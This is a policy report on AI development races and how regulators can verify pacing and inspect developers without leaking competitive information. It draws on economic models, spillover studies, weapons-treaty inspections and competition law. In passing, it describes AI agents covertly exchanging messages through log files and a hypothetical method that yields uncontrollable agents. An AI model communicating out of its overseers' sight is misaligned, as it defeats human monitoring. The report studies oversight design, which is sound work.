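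All four models also assume that a disaster hurts every competitor, whoever causes it, which is why selfish firms show any restraint. The attack on Hugging Face, by contrast, harmed another company, and OpenAI stayed in business. Developers that expect outsiders to bear most of the damage will behave as if the hazard were low, and in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* firms that face a low hazard race no matter how much they can see. Legal liability could bring a developer's own losses closer to the damage it causes. Concern for the public would have a similar effect, and Fudenberg and Koh point out that it would make pacing easier.

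In the extension by Emery-Xu and colleagues, the loser's precautions can also affect the risk, for example because both sides carry out dangerous tests. Each team then receives only part of the benefit of its own caution and invests less in it. In the earlier race with μ = 2 and e = 1, two teams that know nothing about capabilities would choose full safety if only the winner's precautions counted, but a safety level of 0.5 if both teams' precautions counted equally.

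Finally, the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model agree on how dangerous the technology is, but the signatories of the open letter on pacing disagree about whether a coordinated slowdown will ever be necessary. If one developer puts the hazard at 0.9 and its rival puts it at 0.4, the rival will want to race even if a verifier immediately reports every change of speed. Evidence about the danger itself, such as the results of a credible safety test, might change the rival's mind.

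### When disclosure calms a race

Disclosure is most likely to calm a race if it shows whether rivals are keeping to a common pace, and does so before a cheat can build a useful lead. The developers must also believe that racing is dangerous enough to avoid, and be able to respond when someone breaks the pace. A developer can then slow down without having to trust that its competitors are doing the same. Faster disclosure won't persuade developers to keep to the pace if they think the danger is small, but if they think it is very large, they can keep to it even when disclosure is slow.

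Disclosing each developer's capabilities has less predictable effects. It tends to reduce risk when capabilities differ widely, when luck plays a large part, or when coming second isn't a disaster. It tends to increase risk when capabilities are nearly equal, a small lead decides the outcome, and the rivals would hate to lose. In a hostile rivalry, a capable developer that learns it is behind may also take bigger risks.

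A leaked inquiry usually falls into this less predictable category. It may suggest that a developer has reached a dangerous capability, but it rarely shows how fast the developer is moving or whether the developer would slow down if others did. The leak therefore gives competitors a new reason to worry about their position without making restraint seem more likely.

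## What competitors have done

No published study has yet measured how an inquiry into one AI developer changed a rival's conduct. The closest evidence comes from factories, paper mills, listed companies and drug developers, where researchers had many more firms to compare. It shows that firms react to what happens to their competitors in at least two ways. Some comply more because enforcement looks more likely, while others change their research plans because they have learned something about a rival's work.

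### When a neighbour gets caught

The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) inspects workplaces for hazards. In May 2009 its head office told the regional offices to issue a press release whenever an inspection led to penalties of at least $40,000, or $45,000 in some regions. The releases went to local newspapers and trade publications. OSHA didn't announce the cutoff, so employers couldn't try to stay just below it.

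Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, used the cutoff as a natural experiment. A workplace with a $41,000 penalty is probably much like one with a $39,000 penalty, but neighbouring workplaces are more likely to read about the larger penalty. Johnson compared what inspectors found over the following three years at the neighbours in each case, using 9,761 inspections of workplaces in the same sector and within 5 kilometres.

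A penalty above the cutoff made a press release only 24 percentage points more likely, because the regional offices often ignored the rule. Such a penalty also reduced violations at neighbouring workplaces by 0.40 per inspection. If the press releases caused the whole reduction, each one prevented about 1.7 violations per inspection (0.40 ÷ 0.24), or 73% of the usual 2.3. The effect was smaller over a wider area, according to Johnson's online appendix.

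| Workplaces in the same sector within | Usual violations per inspection | Reduction after a press release | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 km | 2.3 | 1.68 | 73% |
| 10 km | 2.3 | 0.84 | 37% |
| 25 km | 2.2 | 0.81 | 37% |
| 50 km | 2.2 | 0.66 | 30% |

The direction of the effect is much better established than its size. The margin of error on the 73% estimate runs from about a fifth fewer violations to almost no violations. Johnson also calculates that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release does, but the estimate in a 2017 draft was 40 or more.

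For AI, the reason the neighbours improved matters more than the exact percentage. When a penalty passed the cutoff, violations of the kinds found at the publicised workplace fell by 0.22 per inspection (25%), and all other violations fell by the same amount (15%). Employers may have learned something about OSHA's priorities, but that can't be the whole explanation, because they would then have fixed only the kinds of violation in the press release.

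Johnson thinks the employers mainly feared their own workers. Violations within 10 kilometres fell by 1.77 per inspection in counties where unions were strong, but didn't fall at all where unions were weak. The employers may also have feared losing customers. Duke's Sanford School of Public Policy, where Johnson works, gives the example of a flavouring manufacturer that lost Starbucks as a customer a week after OSHA publicised its violations.

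AI developers have few unions, but they depend on researchers who could easily find another job, and more than a thousand employees signed the open letter on pacing. Bad publicity about one developer might therefore make the others more careful, even if they don't expect a regulator to inspect them. This is a guess based on a very different labour market, and AI researchers with valuable shares in their company may be slower to leave than Johnson's results suggest.

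### Fines, warnings and letters

Shimshack and Ward (2005), in *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance*, studied a more conventional threat. They followed 217 large American pulp and paper mills, which had to report their water pollution every month. Unlike Johnson, they could therefore see violations whether or not an inspector had visited. Their main analysis covers 1990 to 1996 and has 32,953 observations, each for one pollutant from one pipe in one month.

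After a regulator fined one mill, the probability of a violation fell by about 64% across all the mills that regulator supervised in the state. In the second year the reduction was about 27%. Just over 2% of mills broke their limits in an average month, so a 64% reduction would lower the share to about 0.7%. The other mills responded almost as strongly as the one that paid the fine. Shimshack and Ward conclude that the fine worked mostly by strengthening the regulator's reputation among all the mills for being willing to punish violations.

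Formal warnings and orders without a fine had no detectable effect. An additional inspection also had much less effect than an additional fine. The mills already had about one inspection a year, so they learned little about the regulator from another one.

The evidence has two weaknesses. The first is that the mills reported their own pollution, so one that feared a fine could have hidden a violation instead of preventing it. Shimshack and Ward tested for this by checking whether mills reported more pollution when an inspector was there, and found no clear sign of it. Employees could also go to prison for misreporting. The second weakness is that regulators didn't fine mills at random. If they tended to act after an unusually bad period, some of the later improvement might have happened anyway.

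So far, the EU's requests for information and the FTC's subpoenas look more like the warnings given to paper mills than the fines. They show that a regulator is paying attention, but not that it will punish anyone. If AI developers respond as paper mills did, the first large fine under the AI Act could affect other developers much more than another round of questions would. It would also affect them all at once, because the same office supervises every provider of general-purpose models in the EU.

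Johnson's results partly point the other way, because publicity strongly affected neighbouring employers that had not been fined. But OSHA's press releases named the employer, described the violations and gave the penalty. News that a regulator has questioned a company sometimes names the company, but it doesn't describe violations or give a penalty.

Questions alone can still change what companies write. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) reviews listed companies' annual reports and sends a comment letter when something seems vague or incomplete. In *The Spillover Effect of SEC Comment Letters on Qualitative Corporate Disclosure*, Brown, Tian and Tucker (2018) studied companies that had received no letter about their "risk factors", the section on what could go wrong, and compared the wording of that section year to year.

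These companies changed their text more if the SEC had written to the industry leader, a close rival or many of their peers. After a letter to the leader, they also included more information specific to their own business, which made them less likely to get a letter themselves. They seem to have learned from the leader's experience what the SEC expected.

Something similar could happen with the safety frameworks and release reports that California requires from AI developers. If a regulator criticises one developer's report as too vague, others will probably make theirs more specific. But Brown and colleagues measured what companies disclosed, not how much risk they took, and a developer could improve its report without running any more tests.

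### When the news is about the technology

In all three studies, firms learned about a regulator. Krieger's *Trials and Terminations* (2021) instead examines what drug developers do when they learn about a competitor's research. When a company abandons a drug, its rivals have a reason to carry on, because they will face less competition if their own drug works. They also have a reason to stop, because the failure may mean the whole approach is flawed.

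Krieger compared projects whose developers had just received such news with similar projects that hadn't been affected. The second reason was stronger. Companies became more than twice as likely to end their own project if the failed drug was for the same disease and used the same technology. They reacted less to failures further from their own work, as one would expect if they were learning about the science.

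This is a change of research plans that doesn't come from fear of enforcement. If an AI inquiry revealed that a training method produced uncontrollable agents, rivals using that method might also change their plans and drop it. But an inquiry into a dangerous capability would often reveal a success. A rival that learned another developer's model could break into well-defended networks would know that such a model was possible, and might put more people on building one. Krieger's results are about failures, so they can't show how strong this reaction would be.

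The same news could easily produce both responses. Suppose a regulator opens an inquiry into one developer's hacking tests. A rival might isolate its own tests better because it expects to be next, and also move chips to training cybersecurity models because it thinks it has fallen behind. A useful study of AI developers would have to measure both safety spending and training runs, because the two would suggest opposite conclusions about whether the inquiry succeeded.

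### An AI race in the laboratory

Experiments can isolate the competitive response better than data from real industries can, but they are less realistic. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited 471 people online and paired them as rival companies. Their main analysis uses 2,888 choices made by 338 of the participants.

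In each round, both players chose between Safe and Unsafe development without knowing what the other would pick. Safe moved a player forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5. If both chose Safe, each earned 1 point, and if both chose Unsafe, each earned 2. If they chose differently, the unsafe player earned 2.4 and the safe one 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player ahead at the end won 100 points, and tied players split them.

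The winner could still lose everything in a setback. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. For example, if the maximum was 60%, a winner who chose Unsafe in six of nine rounds had a 40% risk. A loser faced no such risk and kept the points from each round.

The table gives one player's average result in a nine-round race, calculated from these rules. The rival chooses Safe every time in the second and third columns of results.

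| Maximum risk | Both always Safe | Unsafe once | Always Unsafe | Both always Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109 | 109 | 61 |
| 60% | 59 | 103 | 49 | 27 |
| 90% | 59 | 99 | 12 | 7 |

Against a rival who always plays Safe, a single unsafe round wins the race at very little risk, even when the maximum risk is 90%. But if both players reason this way and keep trying to get ahead, they can end up in the last column, which at the two higher risk levels is much worse for both than staying safe.

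Before the experiment, Fernández Domingos and Han registered a prediction that people would choose Safe more often with a maximum risk of 90% than with 60%, but they found no difference. People's general willingness to gamble, measured in a separate task, didn't predict their choices either. The researchers later added a group with a maximum risk of 10%, and people in it chose Unsafe more often than those in the other two groups.

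The clearest of the other patterns the researchers looked for was that people tended to choose Unsafe after their rival had done so. In a model without interactions between the factors, the rival's unsafe move multiplied the odds of an unsafe reply by about 2.4. For someone who would otherwise have chosen Unsafe half the time, that would raise the probability to 70%. The effect was weaker in the type of analysis the researchers had registered in advance. In that analysis, the odds rose by about a third for a player who had just chosen Safe, and the result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

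The evidence on falling behind is weaker still, despite the paper's title. When both players had chosen Safe in the previous round, the one behind seemed more likely to switch to Unsafe. The difference was barely significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). After a player's own Unsafe move, the pattern seems to have disappeared or reversed. Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge that these later analyses were exploratory and don't prove cause and effect.

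The experiment also can't show the effect of disclosure, because every player always saw the rival's last choice, points, progress and accumulated risk. To find out whether verification reduces racing, researchers would have to hide some of this information from some pairs and compare them with the rest. The setback harmed only the player who caused it, and the participants were members of the public playing for small sums, not executives with shareholders and a board.

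Language models playing the role of developers provide very little evidence about how people would respond to an inspection. In *Humans Are More Diverse* (August 2026), Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues had seven AI models play the same game. Individual models tended to play more extremely and uniformly than people did. Models that chose Unsafe at similar rates still reacted differently to a rival's move or to being behind. Some models could recite the rules but lost track of the state of the race, and describing the same game differently could change the models' choices.

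### Promises that depend on rivals

AI developers have written documents saying that their precautions may depend on what competitors do. They revise these documents often, so a regulator or competitor relying on a clause has to check whether it still applies.

The Preparedness Framework that OpenAI published in April 2025 lets the company lower its own requirements if it can "rigorously confirm" that a rival has developed or released a highly dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first judge that lowering them won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and it must announce the change publicly. It also promises to keep its safeguards "at a level more protective than the other AI developer" and to share information that supports this claim.

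The clause rests on the argument that one company's safeguards achieve less if people can get the same dangerous help elsewhere. That is reasonable when anyone can download the rival model. It is less convincing when the rival model has few users, or when the risk is an accident inside OpenAI's own network, which would be just as harmful however careless the rival was. The last condition limits how far OpenAI can lower its safeguards, but the limit depends on the rival's safeguards. If the rival lowered them again, OpenAI could follow and still be slightly more protective.

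Earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had a similar exception, which allowed the company to lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent measures. Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported that under this version, Anthropic would no longer pause for lack of adequate safeguards unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. According to Time, the new policy also commits Anthropic to match or exceed competitors' safety efforts.

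In its February 2025 Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind recommended some protective measures for the whole industry, because they do much less good if only one company adopts them. It wrote that its own adoption of the framework's protocols "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols".

A verifier's report could therefore change what a company has promised to do, even if the report is about another developer. The table shows how this might work under the versions just described.

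| What a verifier confirms about a rival | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| It released a dangerous model with weak safeguards | May lower its own safeguards, within the limits above | Has less to match | Has a stronger reason to hold back on some measures |
| Its safeguards are strong | Can't use that rival to justify an exception | Has to match or exceed them | Has a stronger reason to adopt similar measures |
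| It has almost caught up | No direct effect | The promise to pause may no longer apply | No direct effect |
| It is far behind | No direct effect | The promise to pause may apply, if Anthropic leads the others too | No direct effect |

The first two rows concern a rival's conduct, and the last two its capabilities. Confirming good conduct helps in all three cases. Confirming bad conduct may do harm, since OpenAI could find it hard to "rigorously confirm" a rumour but could easily cite a regulator's report. The regulator might still be right to publish, because its report would also press the careless developer to improve, but it would have to expect competitors might use its findings as an excuse.

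News about capabilities can weaken a promise to pause even when nobody has behaved badly. For example, when US officials held back GPT-5.6, the news suggested that Anthropic's lead over OpenAI was small. A small lead makes a pause less likely if the developer's policy makes pausing depend on a significant lead.

None of these clauses takes effect automatically. OpenAI's only describes what the company may do, Google DeepMind's is vaguer, and Anthropic judges the size of its own lead. An outside estimate would make that judgment easier to challenge, but only if the evaluator were free to publish it.

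### September 2026

The closest thing to a public test of these promises came on 12 September, when Dario Amodei of Anthropic published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed three steps: evaluators embedded in the companies, coordination within the industry and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman agreed that pacing was needed and promised that OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators.

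Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, was less receptive. According to ETV Bharat, he implied on 15 September that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down. He said Meta had already delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, and presented this as a reason companies could make such decisions separately.

OpenAI's reply resembles the matching of moves in the laboratory race, except that OpenAI matched a safe move rather than an unsafe one. OpenAI was also responding to the easiest of the three steps. A company can admit evaluators without slowing down, so the pledge doesn't show that OpenAI would match a slowdown. The access it granted two months later was still narrower than METR's at Anthropic, so a rival may match an announcement without matching the conduct. Competitors could see the difference only because the evaluators and companies published the terms.

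Both chief executives were responding to a public statement, not to the result of an inspection. Anthropic's commitment may not have caused OpenAI's. OpenAI was already under pressure from regulators and its own employees after the attack on Hugging Face, and it might have invited evaluators anyway.

Anyone who tried to measure the effect of the European or American inquiries would face the same problem. Shimshack and Ward could compare fined and unfined states over seven years, and Johnson had a cutoff that separated otherwise similar workplaces. But there are only a handful of leading AI developers, and regulators questioned several of them at about the same time, amid a series of accidents that all of them had heard about. Researchers would at least need dated records of each developer's safety tests, training runs and releases from before and after an inquiry. Most of those records are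 currently confidential.

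## Designs that tell competitors less

A regulator can't stop competitors from drawing conclusions when they hear of an inspection, but it can organise inspections so that competitors learn less from them. In the earlier example, an inquiry raised a rival's estimate of the chance that a developer was close to a dangerous capability from 20% to 60%. The increase would be much smaller if the regulator also inspected many developers it had no suspicions about.

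### Choosing by lot

Suppose the regulator inspects a randomly chosen half of all developers, regardless of suspicion. It inspects the others only if something triggers an inquiry, which still happens to 60% of those close to the capability and 10% of those that are not.

Out of 100 developers, 20 are close. The regulator picks 10 of these by lot and inspects another 6 because of triggers. Of the 80 that aren't close, it picks 40 by lot and inspects another 4 because of triggers. That makes 60 inspections, 16 of them at developers that are close. A rival that hears of an inspection should therefore put the probability that the developer is close at 16 ÷ 60, or about 27%.

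This design requires 60 inspections instead of 20. Competitors can also still learn something when a developer is not inspected. Of the 40 uninspected developers, 4 are close to the capability. That is 10%, the same share as before, because the random draw takes half of the close developers and half of the others from those that would otherwise go uninspected.

| Share picked by lot | Inspections per 100 developers | Inspected developers that are close (out of 20) | Rival's estimate after an inspection | Estimate after none |
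|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20 | 12 | 60% | 10% |
| 25% | 40 | 14 | 35% | 10% |
| 50% | 60 | 16 | 27% | 10% |
| 75% | 80 | 18 | 22.5% | 10% |
| 100% | 100 | 20 | 20% | Does not arise |

A regulator can remove both signals only by inspecting every developer or by choosing entirely at random. Drawing 20 names at random would cost no more than the original system. But on average the regulator would inspect only 4 of the 20 developers that are close, instead of 12, and after an accident it would have trouble explaining why it had ignored a warning.

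Regulators can realistically inspect all the leading AI developers because there are so few of them. For smaller companies and the thousands of smaller data centres, choosing inspection targets by lot makes more sense. Even when every developer is inspected, an extra visit between the scheduled ones would attract attention. Monthly inspections reduce this problem because the regulator can usually wait until the next visit to raise a question.

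A mixed system works only if outsiders can't tell random inspections from targeted ones, so both need the same letters, team size and visit length. That secrecy would also let a regulator harass a company and claim the inspections were random. To guard against this, the regulator could deposit a cryptographic commitment to each draw with a court or a parliamentary auditor, which could check the draw later without telling the industry which companies were selected.

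The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which enforces the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention, has long used a weighted lottery to select plants for inspection from those that make none of the chemicals the treaty lists but could be converted to make weapons. These plants made up about 85% of the nearly 5,000 open to inspection when the OPCW decided to raise its yearly industrial inspections from 209 in 2011 to 241 in 2014.

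Because the selection is weighted, it still reveals some information about the plants chosen. According to OPCW's *Report on the Performance of the Revised Methodology* (2022), the most relevant 22% of these plants received 37% of the inspections planned for 2021. Anyone who learned that a plant was on the list could therefore raise their estimate of the chance that it belonged to the most relevant group from 22% to 37%. This is fairly harmless, because the relevance score reflects how much a type of plant merits inspection, not suspicion of its owner. An AI regulator could similarly weight its random selection by the amount of compute at each site, which rivals can often estimate anyway.

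Some member states complained that inspectors returned to the same plants too soon, and in 2019 the OPCW made early repeats less likely without ruling them out. The remaining chance matters because a plant that knew it would not be inspected again for several years could use the time to cheat. Deterrence also depends on the inspections taking place, and during the pandemic the OPCW carried out only 38 of the 162 it had planned for 2021.

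### Routine and challenge inspections

The Chemical Weapons Convention separates routine checks from accusations. In a routine inspection, inspectors compare a declared site with its declaration. The American Chemical Society describes these visits as cooperative and counts more than 5,500 of them in over 80 countries between April 1997 and June 2014. A member state that accuses another can request a challenge inspection, in which inspectors can go to any site in the accused country. The Center for Nonproliferation Studies explains that this right complements the routine system, which covers only declared sites.

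Because routine visits imply no accusation, governments and companies have accepted many of them. But separating routine inspections from challenge inspections also makes a challenge conspicuous. The accusing state has to describe its concern, give its evidence, and mark the site to be inspected on a map. By February 2004, according to the Arms Control Association, the OPCW had inspected industrial sites 524 times, and no state had requested a challenge inspection, although several had accused others of cheating. The OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025) shows that it still prepares for one.

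States may have had many reasons for holding back, including fear of a counter-accusation or of revealing how they got their information. Still, an AI regulator shouldn't rely on a power it can use only by making a public accusation. It would do better to let inspectors follow up most suspicions during routine visits, and to keep the open challenge for undeclared sites or developers that refuse to cooperate.

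### Managed access

The Chemical Weapons Convention's rules for challenge inspections include managed access, which lets the host protect unrelated secrets while inspectors check whether it has broken the treaty. According to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, the host may cover equipment, remove papers and log off computers. But it must make every reasonable effort to show that whatever it covered is unrelated to the alleged violation, for example by lifting part of a cover or letting an inspector look into a room from the doorway.

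Inspectors must also begin with the least intrusive methods they consider acceptable, and they may not keep material that turns out to be irrelevant. Citizens of the accusing and accused states may not join the team. Most of these measures would have a natural equivalent at an AI developer.

| Chemical weapons inspection | Possible equivalent at an AI developer |
|---|---|
| The host covers sensitive equipment and logs off computers | The developer hides customer data, model architecture and unrelated projects |
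| Sample analysis shows only whether listed chemicals are present | Software reports only whether a job was training or inference |
| Inspectors pick a set number of buildings at random | Inspectors pick a set number of job records at random |
| The host shows by other means that a covered object is harmless | A trusted facility re-executes the hidden job and reports whether it broke a rule |

The timetable would be harder to apply to data centres. The accused state learns the location at least 12 hours before the inspectors arrive in the country, and it can take up to 108 hours after their arrival to let them into the site. Meanwhile, the inspectors and the host record the vehicles that leave. This guards against the removal of tanks of chemicals, but an AI developer could delete a model or send it through an optical fibre in much less time. Managed access to a data centre therefore depends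 on records that the developer committed to before it knew inspectors were coming.

The host also needs proof that the inspectors' instruments collect only what they are supposed to. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying*, an article in the Texas National Security Review, calls this "demonstrable control" over information. The article notes that American and Soviet inspection teams routinely included an intelligence component, so the worry is realistic. A measuring device with a fixed, low resolution gives the host more assurance than one whose resolution the inspectors can change. But to convince the host, the verifier may have to explain how the device works, and a host that intends to cheat could use the explanation to do so. If an army or intelligence agency also uses the site, even a good device may not be enough. Harack and colleagues therefore list keeping AI infrastructure away from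 sensitive sites as a best practice.

### The biological weapons protocol

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans biological weapons but contains no verification measures. In 1995 its members began negotiating a protocol to add some, including visits to laboratories and factories. By July 2001 they had a 218-page draft. According to Pearson, Dando and Sims in *The US Statement at the Fifth Review Conference*, more than 50 of the roughly 55 participating states spoke in favour of using it as the basis for a decision. The United States then rejected the draft and said that no amendments could make it acceptable.

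Commercial secrecy was one of the reasons the United States gave for rejecting a draft protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention in 2001. In the *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001), the American negotiator Donald Mahley argued that a factory's capacity reveals the size of its market and that the arrangement of ordinary equipment can reveal why the factory is efficient. He said a company would have to cover up a great deal, which could itself arouse suspicion, and still couldn't be sure that inspectors had learned nothing. A competitor might also make a false allegation that the company could disprove only by revealing its secrets.

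Mahley had several other objections:

- The United States alone had thousands, perhaps tens of thousands, of relevant sites, and the list changed constantly. Inspectors would see a nearly random sample, mostly in countries unlikely to cheat.
- Even the most intrusive inspections that were physically possible would not have produced reliable information.
- Visits could expose American research on defence against biological weapons.
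- The draft did not meet conditions that the American government considered necessary for ratification by the Senate.
- Some states wanted export controls on biological technology to end in return for the protocol.

Others disputed both the decision and the account of it. Whitehair and Brugger report in *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection* that Secretary of State Colin Powell thought the Clinton administration would probably have rejected the protocol too. Elisa Harris, who had coordinated that administration's biological weapons policy, replied that it would have "embraced" the protocol. Support elsewhere may also have been weaker than it looked. The Acronym Institute reports that delegates suspected some countries had endorsed the draft to score points, because they expected the Americans to reject it. Brugger's *BWC Conference Suspended After Controversial End*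 describes how, in December, the United States proposed ending the negotiating process altogether and the members suspended their conference.

Better protection of trade secrets therefore probably would not have saved the protocol. A government that expects inspections to miss violations has no reason to accept even a small risk to its companies. Anyone designing AI inspections should first show that the inspections can detect violations, and then work on limiting what else they reveal.

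In this respect, the largest AI training runs are more like chemical weapons than biological ones. Few sites have enough chips and power for them, and an undeclared site of that size would itself look suspicious. Smaller runs are more like biological weapons, and better algorithms will let developers do more of the dangerous work in smaller runs.

Rules can partly solve the problem Mahley raised, that secrecy looks suspicious, by requiring every developer to hide the same things, such as its model architecture. Hiding them then gives inspectors no reason to suspect any particular developer. Inspecting everyone works on the same principle. A developer that wanted to hide something more would still stand out, and inspectors could reasonably ask it for other evidence.

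### What other safeguards cost

Information can leak through what inspectors ask, see, take away and remember, and changing who gets inspected doesn't prevent this. Each design below addresses one of these leaks.

| Design | What it keeps from rivals | Cost | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical questions to all developers | Which developer prompted a question | Everyone has to answer, including developers with nothing relevant to report | A pointed question tells every recipient about the problem, and follow-up questions may go to only one |
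| Delayed or aggregated publication | Current capabilities and individual figures | Rivals and the public hear of problems late | With few developers, a rival may be able to work out the individual figures |
| Pass-or-fail answers | The figures and methods behind a verdict | Nobody outside can tell a narrow pass from a comfortable one | Many yes-or-no questions together can reveal an exact figure |
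| On-site review without copies | Files that could leak from an auditor's computers | The work is slower, and other experts can't recheck it | Auditors remember what they saw, and the developer might alter the files afterwards |
| Separate inspection teams | What a team learned at another developer | More staff, and nobody notices problems that several companies share | A supervisor who oversees both teams can pass information on |
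| Limits on auditors' later employment | What former auditors know | Fewer experts want the job | Courts may not enforce the limits, and people can give informal advice |

Regulators need to word their questions carefully, because a question can reveal what they found at one company. If a regulator discovers that one company's agents exchange messages through a log file, it could ask every developer, "Can your agents communicate through log files?" The other developers would learn from the question that this method works, even if they couldn't tell which company had the problem. Asking each developer to list every channel between its agents would obtain the same information and reveal less.

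An average does little to hide each developer's compute use when it covers only a few developers. Suppose a regulator reports that three developers used an average of 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A developer that used 3 × 10²⁵ can calculate that the other two used a total of 15 × 10²⁵. If the average covered only two developers, each could calculate the other's exact figure.

Pass-or-fail answers have a similar weakness. If a verifier can ask whether a training run exceeded any compute threshold it chooses, it can halve the range of possible values with each question, so ten questions are enough to identify one value out of 1,024. The two sides therefore have to agree on the questions in advance.

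If an auditor takes no copies of a developer's files, hackers can't steal the files from the auditor and a government agency can't demand them from it. The auditor can still take away a hash of each file it read, which makes later changes detectable but doesn't stop the developer from destroying the file.

Contractual limits on where auditors can work next are hard to impose in California, where several leading developers are based, because state law voids most agreements that stop people from working for a competitor. A long, paid notice period, during which the auditor remains an employee but sees nothing new, may be easier to defend. American accounting law has a narrower rule that bars a firm from auditing a company if a member of the audit team became one of the company's top financial officers within the past year. That rule protects the auditor's independence rather than rivals' secrets,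 but it shows that lawmakers can restrict particular job moves without banning people from an industry.

### What competition law allows

Developers that share an auditor can face legal problems. American and European law both forbid competitors from coordinating in ways that harm competition, and both can apply when information passes between competitors through a third party. Lawyers call this a "hub-and-spoke" arrangement, with the third party as the hub.

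Two developers don't break American law just by hiring the same auditor. A court would look for an agreement between the developers themselves, such as one to exchange information. Courts weigh the likely effects of such exchanges rather than treating them as automatically illegal. In *Todd v. Exxon* (2001), a federal appeals court allowed a lawsuit to proceed against oil companies that had exchanged salary data with a consultant's help. The court considered how recent and specific the data was, whether the public could see it, and whether the companies had met to discuss it.

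European law can be stricter. If a company receives a competitor's confidential plans and stays in the market, authorities may presume that it uses them, unless it objects or reports the matter. The third party can be liable as well. In *AC-Treuhand* (2015), the EU's Court of Justice upheld fines on a consultancy that had helped manufacturers of plastic additives run cartels, although it sold no additives itself.

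The riskiest information for an AI auditor to pass on would be prices, release dates, customers, planned chip purchases and research plans. A description of a security weakness and its fix is much safer to share, because it helps recipients protect their systems without showing them how a rival will compete. US competition authorities said in 2014 that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns.

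Older American guidelines for health care include useful safeguards. Exchanges of prices and costs were normally safe if a third party collected the data, the data was more than three months old, at least five providers contributed to each statistic, and none accounted for more than a quarter of it. The authorities withdrew these guidelines in 2023, so following them no longer guarantees that an exchange is safe. The leading AI developers would often fail to meet these conditions anyway, because they are few and differ greatly in size. Three months is also far too long to delay a warning about a serious weakness.

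For safety findings, other precautions are more practical. The auditor or regulator should write the warning itself, remove commercial details, have a competition lawyer check it, and offer it to all developers on the same terms. The recipients shouldn't discuss their responses with one another. A government channel is safer than a private one, but it doesn't protect developers that make a separate deal.

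Using the same auditor to enforce a slowdown is legally riskier. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning exhaust better than the law required. The case shows that competitors can break the law by agreeing to limit technical progress, even if they never discuss prices. The carmakers' agreement made cars dirtier than they could have been, whereas a pacing agreement is meant to reduce danger. Still, developers would face much less legal risk if a law set the pace or explicitly permitted their agreement.

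### Filtering what other developers receive

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes a general rule for who receives what information. Only the government would receive information about how developers build and use their models, including compute, training data and planned training runs. Information about risks, accidents and safeguards would go to the government, other developers and independent experts. A report on an accident would describe the dangerous behaviour but leave out the model's architecture and training.

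Developers would receive reports only if they contribute their own, which gives them a reason to join. Kolt and colleagues also suggest that each developer could pay a deposit and get it back gradually as long as it takes part in good faith. A developer required to disclose the results of its safety tests may test less thoroughly, so Kolt and colleagues recommend some protection from lawsuits over what it reports.

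The scheme protects trade secrets fairly well, but it would do less to calm a race. Competitors would receive evidence that a model has dangerous capabilities, such as finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. In the race models, such news can make close rivals speed up. A better filter would tell competitors about the weakness in a developer's safeguards and how to repair it, but not how capable the model was. This won't always be possible. Kolt and colleagues acknowledge that some information concerns both safety and capability, because a technique for making a model follow instructions can make it safer and also more useful.

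An agreement within the industry could work faster because it doesn't have to wait for a new law. The Frontier Model Forum announced in 2025 that its member companies had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. But developers outside the Forum have no right to the information, and the members decide what to report. The agreement also covers capabilities, so it has the same weakness as Kolt and colleagues' proposal.

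A third model is American aviation, where pilots and other staff have been able to report dangerous situations to NASA since 1976. NASA removes identifying details before sharing the lessons. It can't fine anyone, so people have less to fear from reporting to it than to the aviation regulator. AI developers could use a similarly independent office, but anonymity would protect them less. Thousands of pilots might have written a given report, but if there are five leading AI developers, each of the others can rule itself out and has only four candidates left. Kolt and colleagues point out that the kind of test a report describes may reduce the number further.

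### Showing restraint without showing capability

Keeping capabilities secret can reduce imitation, but pacing depends on developers learning promptly about their rivals' conduct. A verifier can partly resolve this conflict by reporting quickly on conduct and slowly, or not at all, on capabilities.

*AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* (Amodo, 2026) gives examples of suitable claims: certain chips are running only inference, a model in use has passed agreed tests, or training follows agreed code and data. The parties would let outsiders check these claims while keeping the model, the data and unrelated site details secret. Amodo builds verification equipment and would benefit if governments adopted the idea. Even so, a rival could act on any of these claims without knowing how good the developer's newest model is.

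Reports on conduct can still reveal capabilities if the rule depends on them. Suppose a developer has to pause when its model reaches a certain score on a hacking test. Once the pause is confirmed, every rival knows that the model has reached that score. Confirming compliance with a compute limit that applies to everyone at all times reveals much less.

The reports for all developers should also come out on the same day, whatever they contain. If a report came out only when something had changed, competitors could infer the change from the date alone. If a broken meter prevents the verifier from confirming a developer's compute, the verifier should say so and then visit the site within a few days.

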